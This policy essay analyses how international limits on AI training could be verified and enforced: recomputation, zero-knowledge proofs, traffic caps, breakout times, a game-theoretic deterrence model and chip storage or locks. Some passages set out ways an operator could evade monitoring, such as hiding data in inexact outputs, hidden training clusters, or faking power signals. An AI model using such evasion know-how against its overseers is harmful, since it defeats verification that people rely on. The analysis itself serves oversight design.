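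These two checks are appealing partly because neither reveals anything about the operator's models or customers. Inspectors see only random numbers and the amount of data that moves.

### Recording traffic and recomputing samples

A more informative check is to examine what the traffic contains. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that sits on every line into and out of a data centre and computes a hash of all the data that passes. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the data. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator stores the data.

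Later, the inspectors pick hashes at random. The operator must produce the matching data and enter it into a secure computing facility, which runs the declared model on the recorded input. If the result differs from the recorded output, that output did not come from the declared work.

Random sampling keeps the number of checks small, as it does in the search for missing chips. If the operator has falsified 0.1 percent of the records, 3,200 random challenges have about a 96 percent chance of exposing at least one, however large the data centre is. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the upfront cost of tapping the outside lines is under 0.01 percent of the cost of the facility, though tapping the far heavier traffic between racks would be harder.

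Inspectors who rerun a model to check an operator's outputs need an exact match. If they accept outputs that are only close, the operator can hide messages in the small differences or hide extra work in the same calculation. But the same model given the same prompt often produces slightly different numbers on AI chips. The chips round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits.

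Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that differences between repeated runs of a model are mostly predictable. With two widely used inference programs, repeated runs matched in every bit if the chip type, the software versions, the division of work between chips and the number of requests handled together stayed the same. Usually only the number of requests changes while a model is running, so the operator needs to record just one extra whole number for each pass through the model. The exceptions were certain programs for heavily compressed models, in which parallel parts of the chip add to the same total in whatever order they finish. Choosing a different program removed the problem.

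Inspectors wouldn't need the same chips to reproduce a calculation. Cankaya wrote software that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, and used it to reproduce a full pass through a 4-billion-parameter model. Earlier methods forced the calculation into a fixed order, which reduced its speed by up to about 20 percent.

This is the most encouraging engineering result among the four checks, but it covers only a handful of published models and two public programs. Major software updates changed the internal numbers by 1 to 5 percent, so inspectors would need an exact record of every version. Frontier developers write their own software and change it constantly, and a single unpredictable component would prevent a match.

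Recomputation also leaves two larger gaps. The first is that the recording device on the data centre's outside lines doesn't record what happens inside. Cankaya and colleagues say the device prevents the results of secret work from leaving but doesn't directly prevent the work. An operator could train a model, keep it inside the data centre, and remove it on the day it abandons the agreement. Memory wipes would destroy that model, which is probably the best reason to combine them with recomputation.

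The other gap is that a perfect match proves only that the declared program ran. Someone must still determine that the program isn't training. The simplest solution is for the facility to check each sample against a list of approved models and inference software. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a MIRI working paper, includes such a list among its goals and expects the recorded evidence to distinguish inference from training. The list would hardly change under an agreement that halts training, but if the agreement permits slow progress, the parties would have to approve every new version, perhaps several a week.

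Operators will worry about information leaking from the checking facility, since it handles their models and their customers' conversations. If no more than 1,000 bits per second could leak, stealing a trillion-parameter model would take about 250 years, but a description of a better training method might leak in a few minutes.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the leak, because it shows mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. An operator could publish a hash of an approved model's parameters, then prove that a given answer came from running that model on a given prompt, without ever putting the model on an inspector's machine.

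The drawback is that proving a computation takes far longer than running it. In a small informal experiment in 2026, proving a single output from a tiny model took more than a million times as long as computing it. Some proof systems can handle larger models. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that one such system, zkLLM, can prove a pass through a model of 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes.

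Sampling weakens the usual objection that such proofs are impractical. If each proof took one chip 15 minutes, a hundred chips could produce 9,600 proofs a day. If none failed that day, we could say with 95 percent confidence that less than about 0.03 percent of the answers were false. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, this would occupy only 0.1 percent of them.

The numbers are less favorable for the largest models. If proving a token (a word or part of a word) takes a million times as much computing as generating it, an operator who set aside 0.1 percent of its computing for proofs could prove one output token in a billion. It could then falsify about a billion tokens before it should expect to be caught. The computation for each falsified token might hide some 30 kilobytes of data, mostly in the temporary memory a model keeps of a conversation, for a total of about 30 terabytes. The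 million-fold figure is also disputed, because a proof that has to cover the whole preceding conversation could take thousands of times more computing still.

Existing proofs also work with whole numbers, while AI chips work with rounded decimals, so the proofs check a slightly different calculation from the one that ran. They generally reveal the model's design, though not its parameters. Mistakes in the proof software are another risk, since a missing condition can let an operator prove something false without anybody noticing.

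Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to avoid several of these problems for training, though not for inference. The developer would commit to its model design, data and starting parameters before a run, and publish hashes of its intermediate results during it. If challenged on a step, it would rerun that step on its own chips and prove only that randomly chosen parts of the result match the hashes. They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of a run, compared with an earlier estimate of about 500,000 times the cost. They also estimate that a working demonstration would take about 36 months.

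Most of the overhead comes from making training repeatable, and this part was measured on a 7-billion-parameter model using eight H100s. The rest of the estimate is largely projected, and the paper lists thirteen unsolved problems. The design would help an agreement that permits training up to a limit, because a developer could prove how large its declared run was. It doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or models that activate only some of their parameters for each word, which include many of today's largest.

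### Bounding what goes into each output

All the methods that recompute or prove an answer need some rule for telling inference from training. In *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, Reuter and colleagues (2026) offer one that doesn't require inspectors to read the program. They call a workload compartmentalized if it splits into many separate jobs, each with a small input, a small output and little computation. They argue that inference is naturally compartmentalized and that frontier training can't be, even with methods designed to evade the check.

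An inference job starts from a fixed model. A prompt of a million tokens takes up about 2 megabytes, and anyone with the model and the prompt can reproduce the answer with a modest calculation. A training run on a trillion tokens depends on a million times more text, about 2 terabytes, and correspondingly more computing.

The obvious trick of cutting the training run into small jobs would require giving each job the model as the previous job left it. That changed model isn't part of the fixed starting point, so it would have to count as input. For the largest open models, it comes to 10 or 20 terabytes, millions of times the size of a long prompt.

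This seems the most promising answer to the problem of definition, because it limits quantities that inspectors can measure without exposing the operator's secrets. But its margin shrinks for smaller jobs. The 91-billion-parameter model needs 1.3 terabytes, which is still far too much. Developers can also adapt a model with a method called LoRA, which trains a small set of extra parameters that may take up only tens or hundreds of megabytes. That is close to the size of a long prompt, or of a video that a customer might legitimately send. Reuter and colleagues aim their guarantee at frontier training runs, so an agreement that also limits post-training would need additional measures.

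### When training consists mostly of inference

The distinction between training and inference is weakest in reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model's reasoning after pre-training. The model attempts many problems, a program grades the attempts, and training makes answers like the successful ones more likely. Most of the computing can go into producing the attempts, which is inference. A rack producing attempts has the same traffic, memory use and power draw as one answering customers.

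A party could exploit this by using its declared racks to produce attempts with an approved model and a much smaller hidden cluster to calculate the changes to its parameters. It would then have to load the new parameters into the declared racks. At 10 megabytes per second, loading a full trillion-parameter model takes 28 hours, but loading a 1-gigabyte set of LoRA parameters takes 100 seconds. A cap on incoming data therefore matters as much as one on outgoing data, and it is harder to set low because customers send images and video. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list both reinforcement learning and LoRA among the cases their limit may miss.

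Checking which model is running works better. After the first training update, the model in the declared racks is no longer the approved one, so a recomputed sample won't match. This is true even if the work closely resembles inference, provided the inspectors sample often enough and the approved list contains each model's fixed parameters rather than just its name.

Restricting declared racks to inference on an approved model doesn't stop a party from using that model's answers to train a different model in a hidden cluster. The declared racks would run only permitted inference, and no check on them could reveal what happened to the answers afterwards. The hidden cluster would still have to do the training, so its size would limit what the party could train.

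Drafters must also decide whether a limit on training compute covers the inference that a reinforcement-learning run uses to produce attempts. Suppose a run uses 10^24 FLOP and, as a hypothetical share, 90% of that goes into producing attempts. Counting only the compute spent updating the model puts the run at 10^23 FLOP, exactly the MIRI draft's limit for post-training, while counting everything puts it at ten times the limit. Counting everything is safer, but inspectors would then need to know which inference served a training run and which served a customer, and often only the operator could tell them.

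Some proposals would use signals such as power use to classify work as training or inference, but these signals look easy to fake. In one informal experiment, an AI model trained a small neural network while varying the chip's power draw so that the graph traced the outline of a reclining man. Someone hiding training would only have to imitate the power draw of a busy chatbot, which is a much simpler pattern.

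### Breakout time after the devices come out

Each of these checks makes secret training slower or riskier. None of them damages the chips, so a party that expels the inspectors gets its training capacity back. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that engineers could install a simple software limit in a couple of person-weeks, and removing it should take far less work. The table gives rough estimates for a party with 10,000 H100s that has its data and training software ready. The longest estimate is again based on the 19 days at Colossus.

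| What restrained the cluster | What the party must do | Time before training starts | Time to complete 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software limit on traffic | Change a setting | Hours | About 3 days |
| Recomputation or proofs, with the fast network left in place | Stop answering challenges | Hours | About 3 days |
| Limiting devices on each rack, with the fast network left in place | Disconnect them or run cables around them | Days | Under a week or so |
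| Removal of the backend network | Reinstall cables and switches, and test them | One to three weeks | 10 days to about 3 weeks |

Removing the backend network is the only one of these measures that adds much delay, and only if the party can't store the switches and cables nearby. Taking them abroad or destroying them would add more. The party could still use slower equipment, and it might not need much for a run this small, since a few racks working almost independently could finish within weeks. For a run of 10^27 FLOP on 500,000 chips, which takes 58 days, the computing accounts for more of the delay than the rewiring.

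The checks also affect breakout time by limiting how much training a party can do before it leaves. Suppose an operator with those 500,000 chips secretly devotes 100,000 of them to training. Without any check, the 100,000 chips would complete the run in 290 days, and the party could announce its withdrawal with the model already finished. If a traffic cap slows them tenfold, a year of cheating completes only about a week's worth of the 58-day run. Even a modest slowdown is therefore useful, as long as inspectors also wipe or search the storage where the unfinished model would sit. Slowing training by much more than a thousandfold adds little if 0.1 percent of the world's chips are hidden anyway, as in *Plan A*'s most optimistic estimate.

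An open breakout would at least be obvious, because the hashes would stop arriving within seconds. An operator could blame a broken device or a software fault, so the agreement should say how long an outage may last before the other parties treat it as a violation. With 10,000 chips, a one-week repair period would be more than twice as long as the prohibited training run. Of the measures proposed so far, only a licence built into the chip would keep restricting its use after the inspectors left, and only until someone found a way around it.

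## Whether detection leaves time to respond

When a party throws out the inspectors, the others know at once. A secret violation takes longer to find, and finding it helps only if the others can still do something about it:

detection delay + response delay < time until a response is too late

How much time the parties have to respond depends on what they fear. If they fear a particular model, the deadline is the breakout time. A party with 10,000 running chips can finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about three days, which is barely enough time for the other parties to meet. If they fear losing a lead, the deadline is the time the violator needs to catch up, which may be many months.

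Gan models a case in which one country's lead in AI is threatened. That country and a second country six months behind it agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months. Both continue safety research and keep adding chips.

### Why a follower six months behind needs a year

The follower improves partly through its own research and partly by picking up the leader's advances, which Gan calls diffusion. It might copy published methods, for example, or train on the outputs of the leader's models. Gan assumes that diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so the follower gains less from it as the gap narrows.

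Suppose a leader and a follower each gain 5 points of capability a month, and the leader is six months, or 30 points, ahead. The follower gets 1 of its monthly points from its own research and 4 from diffusion. If the leader halts, the follower takes about 12 months to catch up, rather than the six it would take at a steady 5 points a month, because diffusion slows as the gap closes. Diffusion brings only 2 points a month once the follower has closed half the gap, and almost nothing near the end.

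In symbols, let G be the gap, a the follower's own progress per month, and δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes per month:

catch-up time = (1 ÷ δ) × ln(1 + δG ÷ a)

With a = 1, G = 30 and δ = 4/30, the result is 12.1 months. In Gan's full model, research also speeds up as chips and models improve. In that model, diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and accounts for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

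The 12 months is an assumption Gan took from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan worked out how much diffusion would make both figures true, but nobody has measured how much actually occurs. Scher and colleagues think an American pause might gain only around six months. In the example, a follower that made all its progress by itself would take that long to catch up.

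### How the window shrinks during a pause

While both countries comply with the pause, the gap between them stays the same, but the follower gains chips and could close the gap faster if it started cheating later. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. Under these assumptions, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated from the start of the pause, 8.61 months if it began after a year, and 5.74 months if it began after two.

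A fixed inspection standard can become too slow as a pause goes on, even while everyone complies. If inspectors take ten months to find a violation, the leader can still restart in time if the follower began cheating on the first day of the pause. If the follower began a year into the pause, it will have been ahead for more than a month by the time inspectors find the violation.

### How much monitoring deters a breakout

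Gan assigns each country a value of 1 for surviving and 4 for full control over what follows. Each country expects half of that control if both develop AI or both pause. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither develops AI, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

| What happens | Calculation | Payoff to the country |
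|---|---|---|
| It advances and the other never answers | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so they race and get 1.0 each.

Now suppose that monitoring would turn up a violation at an average rate of m findings a month. The chance of at least one finding within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). If the other country finds out in time, it restarts and the cheater gets the race payoff of 1.0. Otherwise the cheater gets 3.2. Complying is at least as good as cheating when:

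3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

This requires e^(−mw) to be at most 1.5 ÷ 2.2, or 0.68. The product m × w must therefore be at least 0.383, so a shorter window requires more monitoring.

Monitoring costs each country 27 × m, and each gains 1.5 from a mutual pause compared with a race, so neither will accept an m above 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556. Deterring cheating requires an m of at least 0.383 divided by the window in months. The critical window is therefore 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months. If the window is any shorter, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs each country more than it gains from the pause.

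| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Findings per month needed | Cost of monitoring, out of a gain of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 1.80 |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, after which the countries would rather race than cooperate. Until then, meeting Gan's condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because a country that expects its rival to race will race too, even with adequate monitoring.

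Surprisingly little monitoring would be enough early on. At the start, monitoring that took an average of 31 months to find a violation would be enough. Monthly inspections, each with a 5 percent chance of exposing the violation, would be enough for roughly the first 16 months.

The detection rate needed for deterrence can be this low because Gan requires only that cheating not be worthwhile on average. At that rate, a country that cheats still has about a 68 percent chance of escaping detection until it is too late to respond. A government that wanted control more than Gan assumes might well accept those odds. To cut that chance to 10 percent on the first day, the parties would need about 0.19 findings a month, around 3.5 times the most that either would pay for.

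### What moves the date

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
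| The leader expects 55 percent of the control in a race | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never possible |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The countries are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never possible |

If monitoring cost half as much, the length of the pause would set the limit, because a follower that started cheating after month 31.8 could not catch up before the scheduled restart.

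Matched safety research helps by making the pause more attractive. In Gan's illustration, it lowers the chance of catastrophe under mutual compliance from 10 to 6.8 percent. Each country then has more to lose by cheating and will pay more for monitoring, so the critical window falls to 5.44 months. Inspectors would also have to verify the safety work, but the benefit remains unless this raises the cost of monitoring by more than about a quarter.

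Closely matched rivals have less time to respond to cheating. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the countries are also equal in capability, any secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead. Gan must then ask how long a lead must be before it is decisive.

Whether Gan's agreement is possible depends on the disputed catch-up time. If Scher and colleagues are right that an American pause would gain only six months, the window would start below the critical 6.89 months, and the agreement would be impossible at the baseline price of monitoring. At half that price, the critical window is 3.45 months, so the agreement could at least begin.

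### How far to trust month 18.9

Gan describes the payoffs as illustrative and writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, though the date is very sensitive to these payoffs. The 10 to 40 percent risks in the payoff table are also milder than those in Gan's simulation of AI development, where a race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time and a 36-month mutual pause cuts that to 2.3 percent.

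With those risks included in the payoffs, the leader would at first rather let a cheater get ahead than race. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk has fallen enough for the leader's threat to race to work, and cooperation is possible until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28 percent risk, the leader would respond to a breakout by racing from the first day, but the pause is worth so little that cooperation ends in month 0.1.

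The simulated benefit of a pause depends on another strong assumption, that the first country to finish developing top-level AI ends the danger from the other country's program. Under that assumption, a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 7 percent chance of catastrophe. If the second country also completes its program, the chance is 79 percent.

Being overtaken during the pause may also not be decisive. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader does nothing until the scheduled restart in month 36, the follower passes the frozen leader. It then has no one to learn from, and its own research is only about an eighth as fast as the leader's. The leader restarts and still reaches the final level of AI first, in month 39.6. Under these assumptions, a breakout doesn't change who finishes first, so it benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps for a cyberattack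 or a military threat.

The model omits some things that would make the agreement harder to keep. It assumes that every finding is true and public, but real inspectors would sometimes raise false alarms, and a leader that restarted because of one would end the agreement without cause. However, Gan considers only one round of decisions at a time, and countries that expect to deal with each other for decades have more reason to comply than the model assumes.

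The growth rate of compute is easier to check. Doubling every six months means a fourfold increase each year, somewhat faster than in 2025, when the world's stock tripled. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that growth will slow because larger projects take longer to build. In its extrapolation, each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds a year to the lead time.

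In *Plan A*, the scenario that Gan sets out to test, compute also grows much more slowly during the pause from 2035 to 2040. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, it grows by 0.1 to 0.3 factors of ten a year from 2034, doubling every one to three years. If compute doubles every year and Gan's other numbers stay the same, the window doesn't reach 6.89 months until about month 42. If compute doubles every 18 months, the window reaches that length in about month 65, after a five-year pause has ended.

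But each added chip may matter more than Gan assumes. Under the square-root rule, ten times the compute makes research about 3.2 times as fast. Forethought, a research organisation, cites an AI Futures Project estimate of about five times as fast.

### Stopping the clock by freezing the stock

In Gan's model, the time the follower needs to catch up shrinks only because its research capacity grows. With no growth from the first day, the follower needs about 15 months whether it starts cheating in month 1 or month 30. That is well above the critical window, so growth in the follower's compute would no longer limit how long the agreement can last.

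A later freeze preserves less catch-up time. If the parties let compute grow for a year and then froze it, the catch-up time would stay at a little over ten months.

The MIRI draft doesn't require a limit on the total stock of chips, so the parties could comply fully while their response windows shrank. A cap on operating chips alone has the same weakness. This is a strong argument for limiting the total stock as well as training runs and clusters.

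Even under a full freeze, a follower can speed up its research by moving chips from inference. In Gan's model, doubling the compute used for research makes the research about 1.4 times as fast, which would cut the 15 months to between 12 and 13. The follower could do this only once, whereas a growing stock of chips shortens the window every month.

Forethought makes a similar case against *Plan A*, which holds back software while compute grows roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal collapsed in 2033, AI systems could improve their successors about 25 times as fast as they could have at the outset, so progress that would have taken a year would take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, they could do so about 600 times as fast, and the same progress would take less than a day. The AI Futures Project accepts that unused compute could have this effect.

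Forethought leans towards the opposite approach, at least at first, which is to stop building chips and factories and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. Governments could easily add hardware later, but would find it very hard to destroy data centres they had already built. In the online discussion of *Plan A* (also known as *AI 2040*), one contributor guessed that restricting the supply of compute could by itself gain 15 to 30 years.

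Both approaches have drawbacks. Forethought concedes that progress through hardware is probably safer, since developers can use large models whose reasoning people can read, and that better software is likely to leak to covert projects. Freezing hardware also does nothing about published algorithms that the parties have agreed not to use. A country that broke the agreement could adopt all of them almost at once, a possibility Gan's model leaves out.

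### What the other parties could do

In Gan's model, the leader responds to a breakout by restarting its own program. The threat to restart is credible in the baseline because restarting recovers control worth 1.2, while the development spending and added risk total 0.8. Restarting is no longer worthwhile if the leader thinks a race would probably be fatal. A government that signed because it feared extinction is therefore the least likely to carry out this threat.

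The response also does not remove the danger. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which studies agreements built on secure devices in AI chips, predicts that states would respond to cheating partly by no longer verifying and complying themselves. It says this would be more dangerous for everyone involved.

How quickly the leader can restart depends on what the agreement did to its hardware. Gan's baseline has no delay, which is reasonable for a running cluster that needs a few days to switch. A leader that had to install 100,000 stored chips would need at least four months, and cooperation would then be possible only until about month 4. If restarting took more than about five months, the agreement could not work even at the start. Measures that make a limit hard to reverse therefore slow down a cheater but also weaken the leader's threat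 to restart, so an agreement that relies on them needs another way to respond to cheating.

The MIRI draft gives an accused party five days to clarify its conduct before the others move on to measures such as sanctions. Five days is short by diplomatic standards, but 10,000 chips could complete the prohibited run in that time. Sanctions would then usually take much longer to change the party's behavior.

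Sanctions are also hard to use against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) points out that both have a veto in the UN Security Council, which they can use to shield themselves and their allies from sanctions. Finke expects that material penalties would have little effect on great powers, which would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A good reputation is worth most if countries with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with each other, and Finke isn't sure they would.

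Restrictions on chips and technology probably do more good before a violation than after one. Gan calculates that cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter would lengthen its catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months. It would lengthen to 14.9 months if diffusion were halved, for instance through better security at the leader's companies.

Some strategists think states will deter one another by threatening to wreck any AI project that gets too far ahead, an arrangement they call mutual assured AI malfunction. The methods range from covert sabotage and cyberattacks to bombing data centres. The MIRI draft also provides for sabotage, seizure of hardware and military strikes as a last resort. An attack prepared in advance could work within hours, so it is one of the few responses that might stop a short training run.

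A state that would attack a rival's AI project still has to know when to strike. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe a rival's progress than supporters of deterrence admit. Inspections under an agreement would help, at least at declared sites. Relying on attacks also risks escalation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learn to protect their projects against cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles will be left, which would be dangerously unstable.

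*Plan A* relies on each country threatening to destroy the other's data centres if the other cheats. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out this threat. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed its data centres, China would expect to lose its own in return. The fear of retaliation that stops a country from launching a nuclear attack would here stop it from enforcing the agreement.

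Enforcement would also require more destruction over time. To prevent a quick recovery, the enforcing country would have to destroy chip factories and automated industry as well, which by the late 2030s could make up most of the physical economy. China would have another reason to hesitate, because by Forethought's figures it would have a much smaller share of the surviving compute than it had of the total before the destruction.

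If a burst of AI progress could finish within days, a delayed response would come too late. Forethought therefore suggests letting highly reliable AI systems decide to bomb data centres without human approval. This would prevent hesitation, but a single false alarm could destroy much of the world economy.

Each party could hold a key to the licences that the others' chips need to run, and refuse to renew a violator's. This would be fast, less violent than bombing, and far cheaper. Finke treats it as the favourable case but doesn't count on it, since the hardware isn't in place. Forethought adds that a cheater might secretly disable the shutdown mechanism before starting to cheat.

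The parties can also try to gain time by putting controls in place beforehand that would slow a violator's training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends controls that would make a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long. For a party with 10,000 chips, that would stretch a run of 10^24 FLOP from three days to more than nine months, long enough to make most of these responses possible. The controls would have to keep working even after the violator tried to defeat them.

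## Destroying, storing or relocating chips, and the terms of withdrawal

Controls that slow a violator's training also slow an honest party that wants to resume training in response. A government will usually give up training only if it can start again should a rival cheat. To start again, it needs chips, electricity and staff, but a dishonest government could use the same hardware to break out of the agreement.

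The parties can avoid this dilemma in two ways. A party that can stop a cheater, for example by destroying the cheater's chips, has less need to resume. A chip with a suitable lock might also work only while other parties consent. An agreement that uses neither method has to leave the parties able to resume without rewarding whoever moves first.

### When equal ability to resume is stable

Suppose two states own the same number of H100s and each can resume training within days. One secretly starts a run of 10^26 FLOP, and the other takes 30 days (an invented figure) to notice, decide and start its own run.

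| Chips each state owns | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Cheater's progress when the other state starts |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 days | 10 percent |
| 50,000 | 58 days | 52 percent |
| 100,000 | 29 days | Finished |
| 500,000 | 5.8 days | Finished more than three weeks earlier |

If each state has 10,000 chips, cheating gains little, because the cheater is only 10 percent of the way through its run when the other state starts 30 days later. With 100,000 chips each, the cheater finishes before the other state starts, so a state that merely suspects its rival has a reason to go first. Equal stocks are therefore stabilising only if they are small relative to the run the parties fear, or if detection is very fast. If the other state could start after three days instead of 30, a cheater with 100,000 chips would also be only 10 percent of the way through.

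Forethought thinks the growing stock of chips under *Plan A* would create the same temptation. By the 2030s, a single secret project might reach superintelligence within a week, and anyone who feared this would be tempted to do it first. The number of companies and countries with enough chips to try would also keep rising.

### Destroying surplus chips, sealing them or keeping them in use

Destroying chips gives the longest breakout time and is the easiest option to verify, because inspectors need to watch it just once. However, they can only watch the destruction of chips that have been declared.

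Destruction is harder to make fair. If one state has 80,000 chips and a rival has 8,000, destroying half of each stock preserves the larger state's tenfold lead. If each destroys 8,000, the smaller state has none left. If both must come down to 8,000, the larger state loses its whole advantage and destroys chips that cost more than $2 billion at 2025 prices. Destruction also favours whichever state can buy replacements first. A state that relied on Chinese factories would have to rebuild with slower chips.

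Sealed storage at home costs less and is easier to reverse. A party could have 1,000 stored chips training in about three weeks and 100,000 in four months at the earliest. Iran's stored centrifuges show that such a measure can be completely reversed. However, stored chips fall behind new ones. If new chips keep improving by a factor of 1.35 a year, as Dean assumed, a chip that leaves storage after five years will be less than a quarter as fast as a new one. The owner can then take less reassurance from the reserve each year, unless the agreement has also stopped the production of better chips.

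Continued supervised use, as in the MIRI draft, is the cheapest option and the quickest to reverse. The notes at If Anyone Builds It say that gathering chips into monitored sites is the only feasible option at present, short of destroying every existing stockpile, because today's chips have such limited security features. They add that gathering the chips would make it easier for other parties to destroy them if their owner kept violating the treaty. Destruction therefore remains possible later, but a party with running chips can break out in days, before anyone destroys them.

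### Building within a rival's reach

*Plan A* proposes that the United States build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and that China build its own in Canada, as co-author Daniel Kokotajlo explained in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If the agreement collapsed, each country could seize the other's sites. Kokotajlo expects that staff would first destroy their own chips to prevent their capture, so both countries would lose their new hardware without a missile strike on northern Virginia.

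This only works if the sites are close to the rival. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay by another co-author, argues that at more distant sites the two countries would be more likely to fight over the chips, one side might capture and keep them, or neither might bother to destroy them. For the same reason, Forethought suggests that the United States should keep its forces away from the country that hosts its data centres. Otherwise a cheating government could fly in troops to hold off the seizure until its training run finished.

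The scheme gets harder with a third power. If Europe caught up, it would presumably have to put some data centres within American reach and some within Chinese reach. The United States could then no longer stop a European breakout by itself, and would have to trust China to destroy those within Chinese reach. Forethought also suggests that Europe and China might break out together.

After the destruction, each country would rely on a reserve of chips in "cold storage". *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* proposes that these reserves be small and reflect the balance of power before the deal. By Forethought's figures, the United States would hold 80 percent of the reserve and China 8 percent, although by 2040 China would have had more than half as much working compute as the United States. If the reserves totaled a million H100-equivalents, the United States could complete 10^27 FLOP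 in 36 days once its chips were running, while China would need about a year.

China therefore has an obvious reason to object to these terms. The United States has one too, because it would not regain its old lead in software and chip design if the agreement collapsed. Under *Plan A*, every developer publishes its algorithms, and Forethought expects China to have caught up in chip technology by then.

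### Locks that need a rival's consent

Kokotajlo would combine relocation with a technical lock. Each American chip would regularly need a code from China to keep working, and each Chinese chip would need one from the United States. He recommends both because a government that suspects a hidden flaw in the lock can still rely on the chips' location.

Other proposals would share the keys more widely. In one, all the parties would hold keys to each other's chips, an idea Finke attributes to two 2025 works, Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* and Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* would put most frontier compute in a few secure facilities under an international body that could cut off access. States would keep their own collective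 off-switches, partly to prevent that body from becoming tyrannical.

If five governments hold keys and a chip needs all five to run, any one government can shut down everyone's chips over an unrelated quarrel. If a chip needs only three, no single government can do this, but three governments that cheat together can keep their own chips running.

The parties also have to decide how long a chip keeps working after its last code. A data centre with 500,000 H100s would take 58 days to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP, so codes that expire daily would stop it less than 2 percent of the way through. The same data centre would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in only 83 minutes. Hourly codes would prevent that, but a broken cable could then shut down hospitals and banks.

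A lock of this kind avoids the dilemma because the parties give up the ability to resume. If China cheated and the United States withheld its codes, China would surely withhold its own, and both countries' chips would stop, so the honest party could stop the cheater but not overtake it. Like any halt, a shutdown also makes hidden chips more dangerous, which is a good reason to keep some chips in cold storage despite the quarrels over how to divide them.

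| Treatment of surplus chips | Time to return to training | Cost to the owner | Ease of verification | Main complaint about fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction | Months with working factories; a decade or more without them | The price of the chips | Easy, for declared chips | Favours whoever can buy replacements first |
| Sealed storage at home | Three weeks to four months or more | Lost use and ageing | Fairly easy, with seals and cameras | Each party keeps whatever lead it had |
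| Operation within the rival's reach | Days, unless the rival seizes the site first | New sites abroad, and the risk of losing them | Easy for location, harder for use | Depends on how the parties divide the reserves |
| Locks that need others' consent | Days with consent; otherwise as long as it takes to defeat the lock | New or modified chips | Hard, because each side must trust the lock | The country that depends most on AI has most to lose |
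| Supervised use | Days | Very little | Chips easy to count, their work hard to check | Each party keeps its lead and its income |

### Would governments accept this exposure?

Relocation and shared locks both require a government to make a growing share of its economy vulnerable to its main rival. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic of *Plan A* argues that leaders would refuse because the danger from AI is diffuse and uncertain, whereas this vulnerability would be concrete from the day they signed. A rival could also exploit it for reasons unrelated to AI. If China came to depend less on AI chips than the United States did, it might gain by triggering the mutual destruction, or an unstable president might trigger it on a whim.

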